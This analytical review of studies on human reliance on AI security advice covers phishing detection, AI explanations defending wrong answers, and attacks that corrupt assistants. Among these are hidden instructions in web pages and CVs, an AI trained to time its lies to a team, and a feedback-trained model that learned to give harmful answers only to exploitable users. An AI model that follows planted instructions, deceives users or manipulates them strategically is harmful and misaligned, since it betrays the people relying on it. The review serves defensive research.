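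Researchers were already testing this kind of change on language models when the 2024 studies came out. *KnowPhish* (2024) describes a detector and its developers' attempts to mislead it. One attempt added an instruction to a page's HTML without changing how the page looked. The developers used 200 phishing pages and measured the effect on the models.

The closest thing to hidden text in the 2024 studies is an alteration far down the page. Participants recognised 58% of the fakes with small images at the foot when the page was short, but only 27% when they had to scroll to see the images. The researchers attribute the difference to people not seeing the images, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nobody saw the images, the rate should be close to the 51% average for unaltered fakes. The long pages imitated only two brands, Bank of America and Dropbox, and those fakes may have been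 unusually convincing even before they were altered.

Visitors can see some planted text if they look for it, such as a faint line in the footer or a reassuring word in the address. People noticed problems in the text more often than any other kind, so a plainly visible note calling the page a training exercise would probably be riskier for the attacker than a new background. The note might also reassure some visitors, just as it made the models less likely to flag the page. None of these user studies tested such a note.

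### How the experiments differ from real browsing

The participants in the 2023 and 2024 papers all answered between May and August 2023, and some of the phishing pages were already five years old. Typing errors are probably a less useful warning sign now that chatbots can correct a page's text.

All the studies used screenshots without the page's address, so participants lacked one of the best pieces of evidence against a fake page. They also couldn't click a link to see whether the rest of the site existed. A careful visitor to a live page might therefore do better than these rates suggest. Kulkarni and colleagues defend leaving out the address by citing a report in which 18% of users submitted their login details to a phishing page. But those users may have looked at the address and been fooled by it. The 2024 paper has better support for this choice in earlier studies, which found that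 most people can't use addresses effectively to identify a site.

Participants also didn't know how they had supposedly reached each page. Someone who clicks a link in an unexpected text message has a reason for suspicion that isn't visible in a screenshot. The accounts clerk has other evidence, such as her firm's past dealings with the supplier, and the email about the supplier's bank details may have no logo or login form to inspect. Her chance of catching the fraud could be quite different from these participants' chance of recognising a fake page.

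Other features of the 2024 studies probably made people look better at spotting phishing than they are. The researchers told participants to look for phishing and describe the result as an upper bound, because earlier research found that people who expect phishing are better at detecting it. More than half of the pages were also fake, and the participants' level of suspicion would be impractical in daily life, where phishing is much rarer. Someone who met one phishing page for every 200 genuine ones and wrongly rejected 14% of the genuine ones would turn away from 28 real sites for every fake she met, and would have only an even chance of catching the fake. She would soon become less suspicious to get anything done, and would then miss more than half of the fakes.

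## What do people do when the AI's advice is wrong?

In the 2024 studies, people who judged login pages without help recognised about half of the fakes. An AI assistant can improve on that by warning someone about a fake she would have accepted, but it can also reassure her about one she would have rejected, which is what attackers want. Most experiments on how people respond to wrong security advice used ordinary mistakes instead of attacks. They are still a reasonable place to start, because someone who reads "this looks genuine" can't tell whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused the advice.

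### Tailored advice with mistakes in it

In *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty*, Saka, Vakali and colleagues (2025) tested how well 489 people from the survey platform Prolific detected phishing emails with and without guidance. One group got generic tips like those on many websites. Another got accurate advice about features of the particular email. A third got similar tailored advice with occasional mistakes, to imitate what an AI system might produce.

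Advice about the particular email helped people more than generic tips did, but mistakes in that advice made people less accurate. *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), a short summary on Saka's website, warns that wrong advice may do more harm than good.

Whether it does depends on how often the advice is wrong and on which emails. Suppose people with generic tips judge 60% of emails correctly. Correct tailored advice raises that to 80%, and wrong advice lowers it to 30%. If one email in ten comes with wrong advice, people are right 75% of the time overall, so their employer should keep the tool. But a fraudster who can reliably get wrong advice attached to his own emails faces people who are right only 30% of the time. His emails are such a small share of the total that the average barely changes. (These numbers are invented.)

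Help with spotting phishing emails doesn't always change people's decisions. In *Lending a Hand*, Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues (2026) tested anti-phishing support systems, which are common in email programs, on 453 people sorting phishing emails from legitimate ones in a realistic setting. They found no significant difference in accuracy compared with a control condition. If participants mostly ignored the help, wrong help would have done little harm. An attacker has more to gain from corrupting a tool that people follow, and such a tool also helps people most when it is right.

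### Judging emails and network traffic with a chatbot

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, let people question a language model before they decided. In the phishing task, 34 people each judged six emails, three alone and three with an assistant built on Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta. In the other task, 24 people looked for intrusions in network traffic records, each judging two samples alone and then two with GPT-4. They had studied computer science, but none was a professional security analyst.

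The table shows how the models and people did. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that were malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious items that were flagged. F₁ combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Task | Who decided | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Model alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Phishing | Person alone | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
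| Phishing | Person with model | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Intrusion | Model alone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Intrusion | Person alone | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Intrusion | Person with model | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

People working with the model had higher F₁ scores than people or the model alone. The largest gain was in spotting intrusions, but it is based on very few decisions. Each of the 24 people saw one intrusion while working with GPT-4, so a recall of 0.75 means that 18 caught it, and one more correct answer would have added four percentage points. Everyone also did this task alone first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In the phishing task, half the group started with the assistant, and people did better with it in either order.

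Llama on its own caught every phishing email, and its only mistakes were flagging genuine emails as phishing. The phishing result therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when an AI wrongly tells them a message is safe, which is the error the fraudster targeting the clerk needs.

The number of times people changed their minds, or refused to, is more useful here:

| What happened | Phishing | Intrusion |
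|---|---|---|
| The person was wrong and switched to the model's correct answer | 14 | 14 |
| The person was wrong and ignored the model's correct answer | 8 | 6 |
| The person was right and switched to the model's wrong answer | 3 | 5 |

The advice corrected more mistakes than it caused, mainly because the model was right more often than it was wrong. About 9% of its 138 responses on phishing (roughly a dozen) were wrong, and three people gave up a correct judgment to follow a wrong response. On network traffic, 13% of responses were wrong, which is about six if the percentage refers to the 48 sessions, and five people gave up a correct judgment. These numbers are far too small to give a reliable rate of overreliance, but it is plausible that overreliance is more common with network traffic. Most people can reread an email and judge it themselves, while someone who has never analysed network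 traffic has little basis for questioning the model's answer.

People were also more likely to follow advice that was worded confidently. About half of the model's responses on phishing gave a definite verdict, and the odds that a person followed the advice were nearly five times higher for those responses. Some of that difference may be because the emails that got definite verdicts were more clear-cut. Tariq and colleagues also report that people sometimes ignored correct advice because it was cautious.

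This makes partial attacks look more useful to an attacker. The false cover stories that Choi and his colleagues added to malware rarely got newer models to call it benign, but they did make the models' verdicts milder and less confident. If an analyst gives less weight to a hesitant warning, the malware's author benefits even when the model correctly flags the malware.

In pilot tests, an overly agreeable assistant influenced people's decisions, so the researchers instructed the final versions to form an independent view. The clerk's own assistant may have no such instruction. If she tells the assistant that the email seems fine and asks whether it agrees, it may simply repeat her opinion and add reasons for it.

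### Following advice without trusting it

People can also follow advice that they know is bad. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants got help with security policy from a chatbot that gave deliberately poor advice, such as disabling a computer's screen lock. Most of those who used it recognised that advice as wrong. Some refused to follow it, while others said they distrusted the chatbot but followed its advice anyway. A few noticed nothing wrong and carried out the instructions.

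The good chatbot also gave participants bad advice occasionally, when it made things up. They didn't question this advice and kept trusting the chatbot. The researchers themselves discovered the errors only later, when they read the logs. But when the chatbot gave wrong directions for finding a setting, participants could see that the directions didn't match their screen, and they trusted it less.

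An attacker therefore benefits from avoiding errors that the person can catch by checking her screen. For example, if the assistant tells the clerk to ring the number in the signature, she will find the number there and someone will answer.

The participants who followed advice they distrusted may have been trying to finish a researcher's task, with no real computer to protect. But people at work also have tasks to finish, and some will assume that the company approved whatever its chatbot recommends. Either way, asking people how much they trust an assistant is a poor substitute for observing whether they follow its advice.

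### Explanations written to defend wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan deliberately gave people misleading advice in *When AI Persuades*. Their 205 participants, from an American university and the online work platform Mechanical Turk, each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI's answers were right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

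Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations, usually two to five sentences long. For each one, the researchers specified the answer it had to support, the form of reasoning, the evidence, the tone and the presentation. They had another model rate how trustworthy the explanations seemed and discarded the lowest-rated ones, as an attacker would.

They measure the effect with the *trust miscalibration gap*:

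ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here, q is a question and s is a way of framing the explanation. T is the trust rating a person u gives after reading an explanation, and E_u is the average over people. The explanation e_A defends a wrong answer, and e_B is an ordinary explanation of the right one. A gap of zero means people trusted the wrong answer as much as the right one, and a positive gap means they trusted the wrong answer more.

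The table gives the average ratings, with the gap calculated from them:

| Which ratings | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.75 | 4.38 | −0.37 |
| People relied mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| People relied mainly on prior knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
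| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the second row. When people said they had relied on the explanation (about 65% of the time), they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap positive in their introduction, but by their own formula it is slightly negative for these ratings and clearly negative over all ratings, where the difference is statistically significant. So people did tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not very well.

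People handled wrong advice best when they knew something about the subject or the question was easy. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by about 0.2 points. Even those who relied on prior knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 on average, above the middle of the scale.

The figures in the second row are nearly equal partly because of how the researchers selected the ratings. Someone who recognises an answer as false will probably give her own knowledge as the reason for her rating, which excludes that rating from the row. Most of the people left had only the explanation to go on, so it's not very surprising that they couldn't tell a good explanation from a good imitation. But many people who ask an AI about a suspicious email are in the same position.

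### Does "no significant difference" mean equal trust?

The difference between 4.59 and 4.53 was not statistically significant (p = 0.282), meaning a difference that size could easily arise by chance if the true averages were equal. This doesn't show that they are equal, because a small study could get the same result even if the true difference were large.

The uncertainty here is fairly small. The published difference and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.17, so right answers might have had an advantage of up to a sixth of a point. The interval is approximate because the test treats the ratings as independent, even though each person gave many. To show that the averages were practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter and then rule out anything larger.

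It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. Every wrong answer came with one, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted the same answers without explanations. The right answers came with explanations too, so the gap between right and wrong answers could come from the answers, the explanations or both.

The researchers compared styles of explanation and found that citations and statistics in a neutral tone tended to earn the most trust, while flattery and sympathy usually did worse. Similarly, the AI code reviewers accepted fake security analyses more often than plain assurances. The ranking of particular combinations is less reliable, because each of the 126 had only about 50 ratings of wrong answers. Equations appear in five of the ten most trusted combinations and in all ten of the least trusted.

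The study differs greatly from security work in two ways. Its questions came from MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge that researchers use to compare language models. Participants also only reported their trust, with nothing at stake and no action to take. We can't tell from a rating of 5 for a wrong answer about biology whether the same person would change a supplier's bank details on an AI's advice.

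The proportion of wrong answers is also unrealistic, because people would soon stop using an assistant that was wrong three times out of four if they learned the results. In the study, average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, which suggests that people don't adjust their trust much when nothing shows them their mistakes. The clerk also doesn't learn of the mistake until the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

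### An assistant turned against its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) watched people work with an assistant that an attacker had compromised. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace with nine tasks, and tested 303 people from Prolific, each of whom did three of the tasks. They presented the tasks as ordinary work and told participants to concentrate on getting it done.

In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the assistant recommend the wrong job candidate. In another, the user asked for a software library, and the assistant suggested a malicious one because someone had tampered with its reference material. A travel assistant inflated one company's prices to favour a rival. The attacks took effect in 98.9% of the researchers' preliminary tests with GPT-4o.

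Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable about the assistant's output. They counted "yes" and "unsure" as *perceiving* the risk, and the perception rate was 8.6%. The rate of *accurate identification*, which also required a correct description of how the attack worked, was 2.7%.

Both figures come from people who saw only a general disclaimer at the start. Other participants got stronger warnings, which raised the share who noticed something. Across all participants, that share was 14.1%. The group sizes are uncertain because the text gives 101, 103 and 99 people, while the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate fits the sizes in the tables.

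Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks. In another table, they class 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. That is compatible with an overall rate of 14.1% if most of these people noticed one or two of the three attacks they faced. Taken literally, the 8.6% would mean that more than nine in ten people noticed no attack all session, which is probably too pessimistic.

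The 2.7% is an even worse guide to how many people an attacker would harm, because people can avoid harm without detecting the attack. They might reject a strange software library that the assistant recommends, or choose the best job candidate after reading the CVs themselves. The perception rate doesn't measure harm either, because it records what people noticed, not what they did. Since an attacker had interfered with every task, the study also can't show how often people would report something unusual when no one had tampered with the assistant.

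People using the assistant's output to make decisions did not notice most of the attacks. About 76% of participants had said beforehand that they often check what an AI tells them, but their comments suggest that the checks were shallow. One student looked at the first few items and, when these matched, trusted the rest. An attacker could get past this kind of check by keeping the beginning of an answer accurate, as happened with the false alerts in the Gemini and ChatGPT summaries.

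Participants who were confident that they could identify problems with AI were no better at noticing the attacks than the less confident (8.0% compared with 8.9%). People who reported low trust in the assistant's answers during the tasks noticed 23% of the attacks, compared with 7% for those who reported higher trust. Li and his colleagues treat this as evidence that scepticism protects people, but noticing something odd would itself lower a person's trust.

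### Did experts really do worse?

HAT-Lab claims that IT and technical professionals were easier to deceive than other participants. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, the professionals noticed 6.8% of the attacks and everyone else noticed 9.6%. The professionals also did worse in each of the two groups with stronger warnings. None of them noticed the malicious software library, while 8.1% of the others did.

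Li and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the assistant's work and assume it was produced honestly. A programmer might ask whether a library does the job well without asking why the assistant recommended it. This mistake is plausible, and a code reviewer impressed by a neat technical argument could make it too.

But the researchers report no significance test for the difference between the two groups. If each person did three tasks, the professionals noticed about 12% of the attacks across all three warning conditions, and the others noticed about 15%. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The result for the software library comes from only part of the sample. The researchers also recommended the coding tasks for people with coding experience, so some of the "general users" who did them may have been competent programmers.

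The experts worked in IT or had advanced coding skills, but they were not security experts, and nothing suggests that their work involved detecting deception. HAT-Lab gives a good reason not to assume that technical skill protects people, but it doesn't show that security analysts are easier to deceive than people without technical skills.

An employer also couldn't use the results on education and age to decide which staff need less protection. In HAT-Lab, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the attacks, while people with less education noticed 10.7%. In the study of explanations, highly educated people seemed more resistant, because their trust fell further when the answer was wrong. But they still rated their trust in wrong answers at about 4.3 or 4.4 on average, close to the 4.4 to 4.5 among less educated participants. Older people noticed fewer attacks in HAT-Lab,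 but participants over 65 in the other study lowered their trust by a full point when the answer was wrong.

### Applying the results to phishing and SOC work

The experiments on phishing emails apply most directly to the clerk. Wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, and some people abandoned a correct judgment to follow it. The AI's errors were accidental, though, and the clerk may find wrong advice harder to resist when the email that misled the AI was also written to convince her.

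Unlike many of the quiz participants, she can also use what she knows about the supplier. The study of explanations suggests that this knowledge helps if she considers it before accepting the assistant's reasons.

HAT-Lab's findings apply better to someone who asks for a summary of her inbox than to someone who asks whether an email is fraudulent. The participants had delegated a task and weren't thinking about security, much like someone who receives a false Gemini alert. A person who asks about fraud is already suspicious and would probably notice more.

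For a SOC analyst, the most relevant finding may be that people trusted wrong answers more when the question was hard. The intrusion experiment is consistent with this, since its participants gave up correct judgments more readily than people judging emails did. Both findings come from people who don't do the work for a living. A professional who has read thousands of alerts might find the same records easy, or she might be so used to the assistant being right that she checks less. None of these studies gave analysts an AI summary of logs that an attacker had tampered with, or showed software maintainers a review from an AI that an attacker had manipulated into approving a flaw.

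*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a way to test whether analysts follow an AI agent's advice when it is wrong. The agent helps them sort suspicious emails, and the researchers compare three groups, called Aware, Blind and Control. They look separately at emails where the agent is right, where it misses an attack and where it raises a false alarm.

They also estimate results for a less favourable case, in which 20% of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. Of 1,000 emails, 200 would be malicious, and the agent would miss 40 of them. If those misses were accidental, an attacker would have a one-in-five chance of getting an email past the agent. An attacker who had learned what the agent overlooks could write an email it would miss, and would then need to know only whether the analyst was likely to look at it herself.

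## Can an attacker learn when a person will follow the advice?

An attacker who gets an assistant to give wrong advice can't be sure that the person will follow it. That depends partly on how accurate the assistant has been. She may check today's answer if she caught a mistake yesterday, but not if the assistant has been right for months. An attacker who could predict this would wait to attack until she is likely to follow the advice. He might also cause mistakes on purpose so that she ignores good advice later. Researchers have tried both strategies, sometimes on people and sometimes only in simulation.

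### Six attacks or two

In *Position*, Fan and colleagues turn the rise and fall of trust into an equation. In simplified notation, a person's reliance on the AI is a number R, which changes after each task:

R′ = αR + (1 − α)S

S is a score for the person's latest experience, and depends on how well the AI just did and on other influences, such as urgency and her self-confidence. The weight α sets how much her earlier experience counts. She follows the AI while R is at or above the paper's threshold.

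Suppose the accounts clerk asks her assistant about six emails. Her reliance starts at 0.8, and she follows the assistant as long as it is at least 0.65. With α at 0.5, her new reliance is the average of the old value and S, which is 0.8 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. When she decides for herself, she is always right. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives her reliance before each email:

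| Attacker's plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack all six; she discovers each mistake | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Attack the first and last; she discovers each mistake | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Attack all six; she discovers none | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 |

If the attacker interferes with every email, only the first attack works, because she stops trusting the assistant's advice. If he leaves the middle four alone, the assistant's correct answers restore her trust in time for the last attack. But he needs to hold back only if she finds out about the mistakes. She doesn't find out until the real supplier asks for its money, so until then he loses nothing by attacking every time.

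Fan and colleagues simulated ten tasks with an AI that was right 80% of the time and a person who was right 90% of the time. The most damaging plan used only two attacks, and spreading them out worked better than making them back to back. The simulated attacker knew everything about the system and the person's behaviour.

The exact number of attacks means little because a small change in the person's threshold can change it. In the analysis of two attacks, reliance starts at 0.8, α is 0.8 and an attacked task scores 0.3. If nothing else affects reliance, one attack lowers it to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which equals the threshold. A slightly more cautious person would stop following the AI after that one attack.

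### When nobody reveals the right answer

Experiments with people suggest that discovering mistakes matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them. The advice came from GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

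In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was either right or wrong on all of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of, with an average confidence of 95%. Some students learned the right answer after each question and others didn't. The table shows how many of those who had conversations with the assistant gave up their correct answer on the fifth question:

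| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, a good record made the assistant's final lie much more effective, but without feedback the record made no statistically significant difference. Someone who checks an assistant's first few answers and finds them correct may therefore be easier to mislead later than someone who never checked.

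The 21% doesn't fit a strict threshold, because these students had just seen the assistant fail all four times. Some of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. When the assistant gave only a one-line answer, it changed 6% of minds after four known failures and 25% after four successes.

In the first experiment, students who had seen the assistant fail repeatedly thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as deliberately deceiving them. Similarly, a clerk who notices that her assistant has become unreliable might stop using it without reporting a possible attack.

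### Driving people away from good advice

The attacker must also consider the decisions he doesn't attack. Suppose he can attack one of ten tasks, the attack always works, and the person never trusts the AI again once it has failed. If he attacks the first task, she makes the other nine decisions herself, whereas if he waits until the last, she follows the AI on the first nine. With the error rates from the simulation by Fan and colleagues, 10% for the person and 20% for the AI, she makes an average of 1.9 wrong decisions if he attacks first and 2.8 if he waits.

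If the AI is the better judge, attacking first does more harm than waiting. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the person 30%, attacking first causes 3.7 wrong decisions and waiting causes about 1.5. Security work may often be closer to this case, since people in the 2024 studies missed about half of the unaltered phishing pages, while the models Koide and colleagues tested missed no phishing pages when there was no planted text.

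*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of sabotage on 225 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants identified birds in photographs, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's answer. The AI was normally about 96% accurate, but the researchers could make it err by changing a photograph in ways meant to be invisible to people.

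The researchers expected mistaken advice to hurt trust most when people were sure of the answer themselves. To find photographs that people would be sure about, they had 179 other people identify birds without help. They treated agreement among most people on a photograph as a sign of confidence, and trained a second model to predict that confidence for new photographs.

In the main experiment, the researchers attacked five of the first 16 photographs. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for the others they chose the five that people were most likely to feel sure about. They then showed everyone the same ten photographs, with no attacks and an AI that was right every time.

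People who had seen the AI fail on easy birds agreed with it significantly less often on those last ten (p = 0.031). The AI was right on all ten, so every disagreement was a mistake, and these people were also less accurate. They also reported less trust in the AI, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). It made no measurable difference whether the AI's wrong answer was random or chosen to be especially implausible.

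The choice of photographs had a small effect, explaining about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The experiment shows that some choices reduced trust more than others, but it can't show how much the attacks reduced trust in total, because everyone had seen five of them.

Lu and colleagues then designed an algorithm to decide when to attack. It assumes that each person is in a hidden *trust state*, which can change with every task:

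P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

The probability that a person is in trust state z at task t depends on the previous state, whether people tend to be confident about the task (s), and whether the attacker interferes (a). A second set of probabilities gives the chance that the person accepts the AI's answer in each trust state. The attacker sees each acceptance or rejection, updates his estimate of the person's trust, looks two tasks ahead, and attacks if the expected gain exceeds the cost.

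The tests of the algorithm used only simulated people. When attacking had little downside for the attacker, the algorithm did about as well as attacking every time. When the downside was large, it did about as well as never attacking. In between, it did better than any of the simpler strategies.

One set of simulated people came from the same type of model that the algorithm uses, fitted to the data from the bird experiment, so the algorithm could predict their behaviour unusually easily. The scoring also favours the attacker, who earns points whenever a person rejects an AI answer, even a wrong answer that he caused. A clerk who correctly ignored a false warning would therefore add to his score.

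### An assistant that plans its lies

Losing people's trust hurts an attacker who wants them to follow wrong advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) built an AI assistant that accounts for this and tested it on 25 teams of three university students.

Each team played 25 rounds of trivia. The students answered alone, saw the AI's answer and discussed the question. They then divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to anyone who was right. They learned the correct answer after every round.

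For ten rounds, the AI answered honestly and was right 75% of the time. In the next 15, it could lie. When it lied, it copied the wrong answer of the student with the best record so far, so the lie looked like agreement with the team's strongest player.

To choose when to lie, the AI predicted how the team would distribute its points. For 12 teams, it used a model from psychology in which trust is a random quantity:

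t ~ Beta(1 + w_s n_s, 1 + w_f n_f)

Here, n_s and n_f count the AI's successes and failures, and the weights w_s and w_f set how strongly people react to each. If both weights are 1, eight successes and two failures give an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One more failure lowers it to 0.69. For the other 13 teams, the AI used a small neural network that was trained on earlier games and took each player's last five results as input. In both versions, the AI planned ahead by comparing the damage from a lie now with the influence it would lose in later rounds.

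Teams facing the neural network scored significantly lower than they had in the honest rounds (p < 0.01). Teams facing the psychological model also scored lower on average, but the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). Students gave the AI fewer points as its failures accumulated, but by then they had already lost points because of it.

These results come from real people, but they don't show how much the timing contributed. An assistant that gave false advice just as often, but at random times, would also have lowered the scores, and no team played against one. The neural network did more damage than the psychological model (p < 0.05). This may be because it timed its false advice better or because it gave more of it.

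### Changing the reasons to get a chosen decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed the AI's explanations but not its recommendations. Participants made yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a person earns over $50,000 or whether a text is toxic. The explanations were scores showing how much each detail, such as age or occupation, counted for or against the AI's answer.

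The researchers recorded how 42 to 80 people per task responded to ordinary explanations and some randomly altered ones. They then trained a neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. The network was right 65–79% of the time, depending on the task.

They then chose the decision they wanted people to make and had a computer adjust the scores until the network predicted that decision. The adjusted scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall, so that the two wouldn't visibly contradict each other. This required no access to the AI model itself.

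New participants saw the altered explanations, which were designed to produce biased decisions, such as judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women less. The researchers measured bias by comparing error rates between groups. The gap in false positive rates grew significantly when participants predicted income or whether a defendant would reoffend, as did the gap in false negative rates when they tried to spot biased text. The effect on toxicity judgments was weaker (p < 0.1).

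Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything wrong, but similar ratings are only indirect evidence of that.

An attacker who controlled the assistant's display could leave its correct warning about the email in place, but emphasise reasons the clerk would find unconvincing, such as an unusual greeting, and play down the new bank account. Someone who checked only the verdict would miss the manipulation, because the assistant had warned her. Nobody has tested this with security advice.

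### Who could use these methods

Most phishers could learn little about when a person will follow an assistant's advice. A phisher who sends ten thousand emails doesn't see what the recipients' assistants told them or how they responded to earlier advice. He hears only from those who click, reply or pay. Musaffar and colleagues consider their attack largely ineffective in the real world, partly because it needs immediate and unambiguous feedback.

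Some methods don't require a phisher to know an individual's history. Li and Yin's network learned from one group of people and then influenced others. Fan and colleagues showed quiz participants persuasive wrong explanations that also weren't tailored to each reader. An outsider could test wordings on paid volunteers and send the best one, but would still have to get the assistant to repeat it.

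A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can learn more, because he can read the clerk's replies over several months and see which requests she questioned. He could also send harmless routine messages from the supplier's real address, with text that makes the assistant give false warnings. The clerk would be fairly sure that these messages were genuine, and Lu and colleagues found that mistakes do the most damage in cases like this. He still wouldn't see the assistant's answers, and if she didn't reply, he couldn't tell whether she had read a warning or was away.

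An attacker can learn much more from public software projects, where anyone can often read the AI reviewer's comments on past pull requests and see which requests the maintainer merged despite its objections. The attacker could use years of these decisions to estimate when she overrules the reviewer, and could submit harmless changes to see how she responds. None of the experiments on code review tested this.

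An attacker who controls the advice service is in the best position to learn when a person will follow the advice. A malicious browser extension or a compromised assistant can see the question, change the answer and often observe what the person does next. It can do this for thousands of people and keep a separate history for each. Li and Yin warn that companies need to protect records of how people respond to AI, because a thief could use them to train a model of human behaviour.

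A service can learn to exploit people even when no attacker is involved. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small Llama model to earn approval from simulated users, only 2% of whom would approve of harmful answers. The model learned to recognise those users from their earlier conversations and gave harmful answers only to them. An inspector who tested such an assistant by posing as an ordinary user would probably see nothing unusual.

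## How should the person and the model be tested together?

Tests of models measure how often an attacker can get a model to call a dangerous email safe, and tests of people measure how often they fall for such an email. A firm needs to know the team failure rate, which is the share of attacks that end with a clerk changing the bank details. Multiplying the two test results gives the wrong answer, because the clerk reads the assistant's advice before she decides and it can affect her decision.

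### A formula for the team failure rate

Suppose the assistant always answers either "safe" or with a warning, and let m be the share of attacks it calls safe. The person takes the harmful action with probability a after reading "safe" and with probability w after reading a warning. An attack succeeds if the assistant calls it safe and she acts, or if the assistant warns her and she acts anyway. Adding the two gives the team failure rate:

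F = m·a + (1 − m)·w

Say that clerks change the bank details 60% of the time after "safe" and 10% of the time after a warning, and that clerks without an assistant do so 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows what happens as the attacker gets better at fooling the assistant:

| Share of attacks called safe (m) | Team failure rate (F) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 12.5% |
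| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 60% |

At 5%, the assistant prevents more than half of the losses. At 40%, it stops helping, and beyond that the firm would be better off without it. If h is the failure rate without advice, the break-even point is:

m = (h − w) / (a − w)

An ordinary accuracy test measures m only for attackers who aren't trying to fool the assistant. It can't show whether a determined attacker would push m past the break-even point. It also can't show where that point is, because that depends on how people respond to the advice.

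An assistant that fails badly against one technique may still be worth having. If one fraudster in five uses a technique that raises m to 50% and the rest leave it at 5%, the firm's overall failure rate is 17%. In this example, more than three-quarters of the fraudsters would have to use the technique before the firm did better without the assistant.

### What goes wrong when the rates are multiplied

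If an attack fools the assistant half the time and people fall for 30% of such emails, the formula gives a success rate of 35%, not the 15% that a reader might get by multiplying the two rates.

Multiplying the two failure rates treats a clerk who has read "safe" as if she had read nothing, so it uses 30% where it should use 60%. This makes the estimate 15 percentage points too low. It also assumes that nobody acts after a warning, which lowers the estimate by another five points. The calculation would be more accurate for a mail filter that deletes everything it flags and delivers the rest unlabeled, because nobody would see a warning or a verdict.

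The simulation in *Position* by Fan and colleagues assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the person's and that the attack can't deceive the person directly. The second assumption is reasonable for a sticker that makes a car misread a stop sign, but not for a fraudulent email, which has to deceive the person too.

The failure rate without advice also depends on the attack. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested phishing emails on 101 people in four groups, and the share who clicked ranged from 12% to 56% depending on the kind of email. A baseline taken from another study could therefore make the same assistant look useless or excellent.

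Even the right baseline needs splitting up, because the emails that fool the assistant may also be the most convincing to people. Let h_s be the failure rate without advice on the attacks the assistant calls safe, and h_f the rate on those it flags. The effect of the advice is then:

F − h = m(a − h_s) − (1 − m)(h_f − w)

The part before the middle minus sign is the harm from false reassurance, and the part after it is the benefit from warnings. In the example with m at 50%, if both baselines are 30%, reassurance adds 15 points and warnings remove 10. But suppose people without advice would have fallen for 50% of the missed emails and only 10% of the flagged ones. The team failure rate is still 35%, but reassurance now adds only five points and warnings have no effect. The two cases call for different remedies, and researchers can tell them apart only if people without advice judge the same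 emails.

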